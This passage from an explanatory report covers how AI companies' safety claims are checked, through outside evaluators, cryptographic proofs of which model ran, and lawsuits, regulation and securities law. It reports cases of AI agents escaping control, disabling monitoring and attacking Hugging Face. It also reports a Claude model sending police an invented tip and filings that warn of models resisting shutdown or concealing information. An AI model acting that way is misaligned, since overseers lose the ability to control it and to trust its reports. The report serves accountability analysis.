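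A company should get credit for disclosing facts that nobody else was about to reveal, but that credit need not extend to its interpretation of them. One of Calvin's complaints is that Anthropic wrote to Congress that its incidents were best understood as the result of a configuration error and not as evidence of misaligned goals, then later backed away from this. In October the company disclosed more cases, including one in which a Claude model sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder after being asked to produce examples of using websites. A reader can take Anthropic's word that this happened and still wait for someone else's opinion on what it implies about the model.

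Outside evaluators can also reduce a company's incentive to hide faults. In the earlier example, Tarnwell hid a fault because the regulator had only a 10% chance of finding it. With the same penalties, Tarnwell would lose less by reporting the fault than by hiding it once that chance exceeded 20%. An embedded evaluator who reads internal incident records might raise the chance that far, provided the company can't stop them from publishing.

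### Proving which model ran

Evaluators still have to trust a company on some points, including whether the model they tested is the one the public uses. Cryptography can help them check this without the company having to reveal the model.

The company first publishes a fingerprint of the model, a short string of characters calculated from the model's billions of internal numbers. Finding a different set of numbers with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. The company can later attach a zero-knowledge proof to an answer, which lets anyone confirm that the model with that fingerprint gave that answer to that question, without revealing anything else about the model. If the evaluator tested a model with the same fingerprint, the evaluator's results apply to the model that gave the answer. Such a proof would have shown that the version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in the Arena differed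 from the one it released.

Producing the proofs takes a lot of computing. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported producing one in under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. A company could not produce a proof for every answer, but it could for a random sample. If it secretly used another model for 5% of its answers, requesting proofs for 59 random answers would have a 95% chance of catching it. This would work only if the company had to give each answer before learning whether that answer would need a proof.

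A cheaper method uses chips that sign a statement of what software they are running. It requires trusting the chips' manufacturer and whoever guards the building that houses them, since someone with physical access may be able to tamper with the hardware.

Neither method shows that the model is safe or that the evaluator's tests were any good. The fingerprint may also leave out the classifiers and instructions around the model, which the company could then weaken without changing the fingerprint. The proofs cover only models that the company has agreed to fingerprint. METR's November findings depended on unreleased models that Anthropic was using internally, which a proof about the public model would not have covered.

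## Legal liability for misleading claims about AI

Legal liability can make a false claim expensive even when customers and investors would not punish it. For example, an AI company might exaggerate how well its model resists misuse by criminals. A court can fine the company whether or not the victims were its customers.

A lawsuit can produce evidence of what a firm knew, because a court can order the firm to hand over emails and its managers to testify under oath. If the case ends in a judgment, later buyers and regulators can rely on the court's findings. But most cases settle, often without any admission of wrongdoing, which leaves the public with only an allegation.

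The main routes differ in how much the firm must have known and in who can sue.

| Route | What the other side must prove | Who can sue | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal consumer law | A claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them, or one made without evidence | Federal Trade Commission | Orders to change, with large fines mostly for breaking an order |
| State consumer law (California's version) | A statement likely to deceive the public | The state, and customers who lost money | Up to $2,500 per violation in state suits, and repayment |
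| Securities fraud | An important false statement, usually made knowingly or recklessly | SEC and investors | Fines, repayment and investors' losses |
| Prospectus liability | An important false statement or omission, whatever the company knew | Investors who bought the shares on offer | Their losses, measured from the offer price at most |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
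| EU AI Act, for developers of general-purpose models | Misleading information given to the European Commission, deliberately or carelessly | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |

### The FTC's evidence rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against a claim without proving it false. Under its substantiation rule, a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If Tarnwell prints "99%" without testing its filter, it has broken the rule even if a later test confirms the figure. The rule suits credence goods well because it puts the burden of substantiation on the company, which has the means to test its product.

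The FTC applied the rule to Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found the tool only 53% accurate on general text, little better than chance, because the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing. This closely resembles Tarnwell's soft-water result. The FTC made its order final in August 2025, but Workado had agreed to it without admitting the charge, so the misrepresentation remains an allegation.

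Workado paid no fine in its settlement with the FTC, but it had to notify its customers about the case and must hold reliable evidence for any future accuracy claim. DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", paid $193,000 in a similar settlement after the FTC said the company had never tested its chatbot against the work of human lawyers. Sums like these will not deter a large company, and private citizens cannot sue under the FTC Act.

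The agency is now looking at much larger firms. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that a senior official confirmed on 30 September an inquiry into possible unfair or deceptive acts. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC had sent both companies civil subpoenas by mid-October. The subpoenas reportedly ask for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for marketing materials. The agency would apply its evidence rule by comparing the two sets of documents to see what a company knew on the day it called a product safe. An inquiry is not an allegation, though, and a subpoena is very weak evidence that a company misled anyone.

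### The states' suits against OpenAI

Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 under their consumer protection laws. Many of their allegations are about harm, such as ChatGPT giving dangerous medical advice or encouraging users to hurt themselves. But the states also say OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT is adequately tested for safety, according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They want civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Arkansas also wants limits on advanced AI testing, according to TheWrap.

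OpenAI responded to the states' lawsuits by saying that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company also said it wants policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company". No court has ruled on the suits.

Florida sued OpenAI in June, and Texas has brought a case too. California's suit, filed on 16 November, is more directly about technical claims. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

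That reply has some merit as a complaint about whom the state chose to sue, since Anthropic has admitted break-ins by its own models. It is a weaker answer to the deception charge, which depends on what OpenAI said about its testing, not on how often other companies' models escaped.

The wording of a claim will probably matter a great deal in these cases. American courts tend to dismiss vague boasts as "puffery" that no reasonable person would rely on, so a state will struggle to prove that "safe" was false. A claim of "constant oversight" is easier to challenge because records can contradict it. Both the law and independent checks work only on claims precise enough to be false, which gives firms a reason to keep theirs vague.

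The size of any penalty depends on how the court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). At that rate, 100 misleading statements would bring a penalty of $250,000 if the court counted each statement as a violation, or $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million people who read them. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, calculated at $1,250 per communication.

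### Securities cases over AI washing

Investors who sue a company for fraud under the main federal rule have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly made an important false statement, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused their loss. The SEC does not have to prove reliance or loss. It can win some cases against investment advisers by proving only carelessness.

The SEC's first AI-washing cases, in March 2024, were against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. They paid a combined $400,000 (Gesmer Updegrove, *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures*, 2026). According to the SEC, Delphia conceded to the agency's examiners in 2021 that it had not built the AI it advertised, but kept making the claim. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings.

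In a January 2025 case, the SEC said Presto Automation, which sold a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants, had implied that the system removed the need for human order-takers when most orders still needed one. Presto settled and paid no penalty, partly because of its poor finances.

The SEC brought no cases focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026, then three in August and September, according to The Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026):

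- GenesisAI, a start-up with a planned marketplace for AI models, allegedly invented a customer waiting list and told investors about a business that was never viable. It settled. Its former chief executive agreed to give up $50,000 plus interest and pay a $50,000 penalty.
- Cryptoaiml allegedly advertised AI trading signals with 98% accuracy, although it had no real trading platform and made no trades. The case is pending.
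- TSAI Pro allegedly rented out AI trading bots that did not exist. That case is pending too.

All of these firms are much smaller than a frontier developer, and the last two look like ordinary theft that used claims about AI to attract victims. The operators of those two are probably overseas, so they have no reputation to protect and may never pay a judgment. The cases confirm the widely held view that lying about having AI is illegal, but they don't help much in predicting how a court would treat an accurate benchmark score obtained with a test harness that favors the model.

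The SEC is also watching the larger companies. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters on 30 October that it was monitoring AI companies' disclosures. The law firm Gesmer Updegrove expects future cases to focus more on the companies' finances than on whether they really use AI.

### What a prospectus changes

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe itself in a registration statement, most of which investors receive as a prospectus. If the statement contains an important falsehood or omits something needed to make it accurate, people who bought the shares can sue without proving that the company knew it was misleading. Directors and underwriters can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but this defense is not available to the company.

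Anthropic took on this liability in November 2026. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If a serious falsehood came to light and the shares fell to $60, someone who had paid $83 could claim up to $23 a share. Someone who had paid $111.50 when trading opened could claim the same amount, because the law measures losses from no higher than the offer price. Anthropic could reduce these sums by proving that part of the fall had other causes.

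American law protects many of a listed company's forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings. This protection does not cover forecasts made in an initial public offering, though courts may still give weight to clear warnings. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut its basis. A judgement such as "catastrophic risk is low" could be challenged on that ground if it appeared in a prospectus and the company's own staff had found serious gaps in the argument for it.

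In 2023 the Supreme Court confirmed that investors can sue on this basis only if they bought shares issued under the registration statement in question. The Tech Portal says some Anthropic employees could sell part of their existing holdings from the first day. Someone who bought on the open market may therefore be unable to show that their shares were issued under that statement.

OpenAI has not yet gone public. It filed draft IPO papers confidentially, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI filed confidentially for IPO as rivals race to market*. But Sam Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026 as "ill-advised", according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). Until OpenAI lists, private investors who sue it for fraud generally have to prove that it knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

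### Bans on false statements about AI risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The law also bars developers with annual revenue above $500 million from misleading people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

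Neither ban covers a statement that a company made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. A careless error may therefore be illegal even if the company believed what it said, which is close to the "knew or should have known" test for misrepresentation. A true but selective statement can also break the law if it misleads.

During drafting, the legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about $1 million in revenue every eight minutes. The law will deter large developers mainly if they worry more about being found in violation than about paying the fine.

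The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI disputed this reading of the framework, and the allegation has not been proven. According to IBTimes UK, California's November suit relies on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, so it may not settle what SB 53 means.

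New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with a matching ban, so it has produced no cases yet.

The EU's AI Act protects the regulator, but not the public, from misleading claims. The Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. The maximum fine depends on the previous year's turnover, so it rises quickly for a growing company. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum about $138 million in 2026. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone would raise the 2027 maximum to about $1 billion.

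These powers date only from August 2026, but the Commission has used a similar rule in merger cases. When Facebook was buying WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. Almost three years later, in 2017, the Commission found that this claim was misleading because automatic matching had already been technically possible and Facebook staff had known it. It fined the company €110 million.

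### Laws that require an audit

A ban on false statements works only if someone finds the false statements. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030, a date that would have given the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly's analysis. The final law dropped the audit requirement. It instead requires large developers to describe their approach to using outside evaluators and the extent to which evaluators were involved with each new model, so a company could apparently comply by reporting that it used none.

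Illinois goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028. California chose a registry of AI auditors, which may help a company or agency find an auditor but does not by itself require anyone to hire one. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the Illinois audits will be of little use if developers can pick a lenient auditor and nobody repeats the work.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also calls for outside checks, but a signatory that ignores it breaks no law. House Speaker Mike Johnson described its commitments as voluntary, and President Trump said it was "morally" binding, according to ABC News. However, a signatory that falsely tells customers it is complying may be deceiving them, and the FTC has brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy codes. SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow any such promises it writes into its safety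 framework, and to publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

### Does liability make companies say less?

A company cannot make a misleading statement about a subject it never mentions. If Tarnwell's lawyers see a 2% chance that a voluntary report on hard water will lead to a $1 million penalty, publishing it has an expected cost of $20,000. Even an honest company may decide not to publish for that reason. Critics of SB 53 fear that developers will likewise stop talking about catastrophic risk.

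California's suit against OpenAI draws heavily on the company's own disclosures. OpenAI itself supplied the figure of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that the attorney general cited OpenAI's report that agents had disabled monitoring, and its published research on how hard capable models are to supervise. Another developer's lawyers could well conclude that it is safer not to publish such research.

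But the state also accuses OpenAI of saying too little, and silence is a poor defence once an agency can demand documents. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state complains that the company answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. If they redact a published document, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the full version for five years, so a regulator could later check whether the redaction protected a trade secret or hid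 embarrassing information.

This sets a low minimum standard, because a summary can leave out a great deal and the duty to report incidents is narrow. A "critical safety incident" generally has to involve either death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face might not have met either condition. Companies can also fight disclosure duties in court. xAI sued in December 2025 to block a separate California law on training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

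Prospectus law punishes omissions as well as false statements, so lawyers will list every risk they can think of. Business Today counts about 80 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's filing and 48 describing its business. The warnings include models that resist shutdown or conceal information. This length does not necessarily make the filing candid. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that it plays down the danger and treats the risk to human survival only briefly. A reader also may not be able to tell which of the listed risks worry the company's staff.

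### Which laws count a firm's past violations

How the FTC handles deception depends most on a firm's record. A first case usually ends in an order, and breaking that order can bring a fine of more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook paid no fine in 2012 when it settled FTC charges of deceiving users about privacy. In 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the resulting order. Courts setting such fines must also consider any history of similar conduct.

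New York's law triples the maximum penalty for violations after the first. SB 53 ties the penalty to the severity of the violation and has no separate rate for repeat offenders. Under California's older consumer law, judges consider how persistent the misconduct was. The EU's rules for fining model developers refer to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, but do not specifically mention earlier infringements. A firm's record does not affect what it owes investors for a false prospectus.

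Under securities law, a listed company normally loses the special protection for its forecasts for three years after a conviction for certain offences or a government order against securities fraud. A settlement can trigger this even if the company admits nothing. The rule resembles the way buyers give less weight to claims from a company with a record of misrepresentation.

At trial, American federal courts are more reluctant than buyers to draw conclusions from a firm's past. A plaintiff generally cannot use a company's past lies to argue that it lied this time, because jurors might punish it for its character. But the plaintiff can use an earlier case to show that the company knew its claim was false or that the error was no accident. If the FTC had already ordered Tarnwell to test its filters in hard water, Tarnwell could not plausibly tell a later court that it had never thought of doing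 so.
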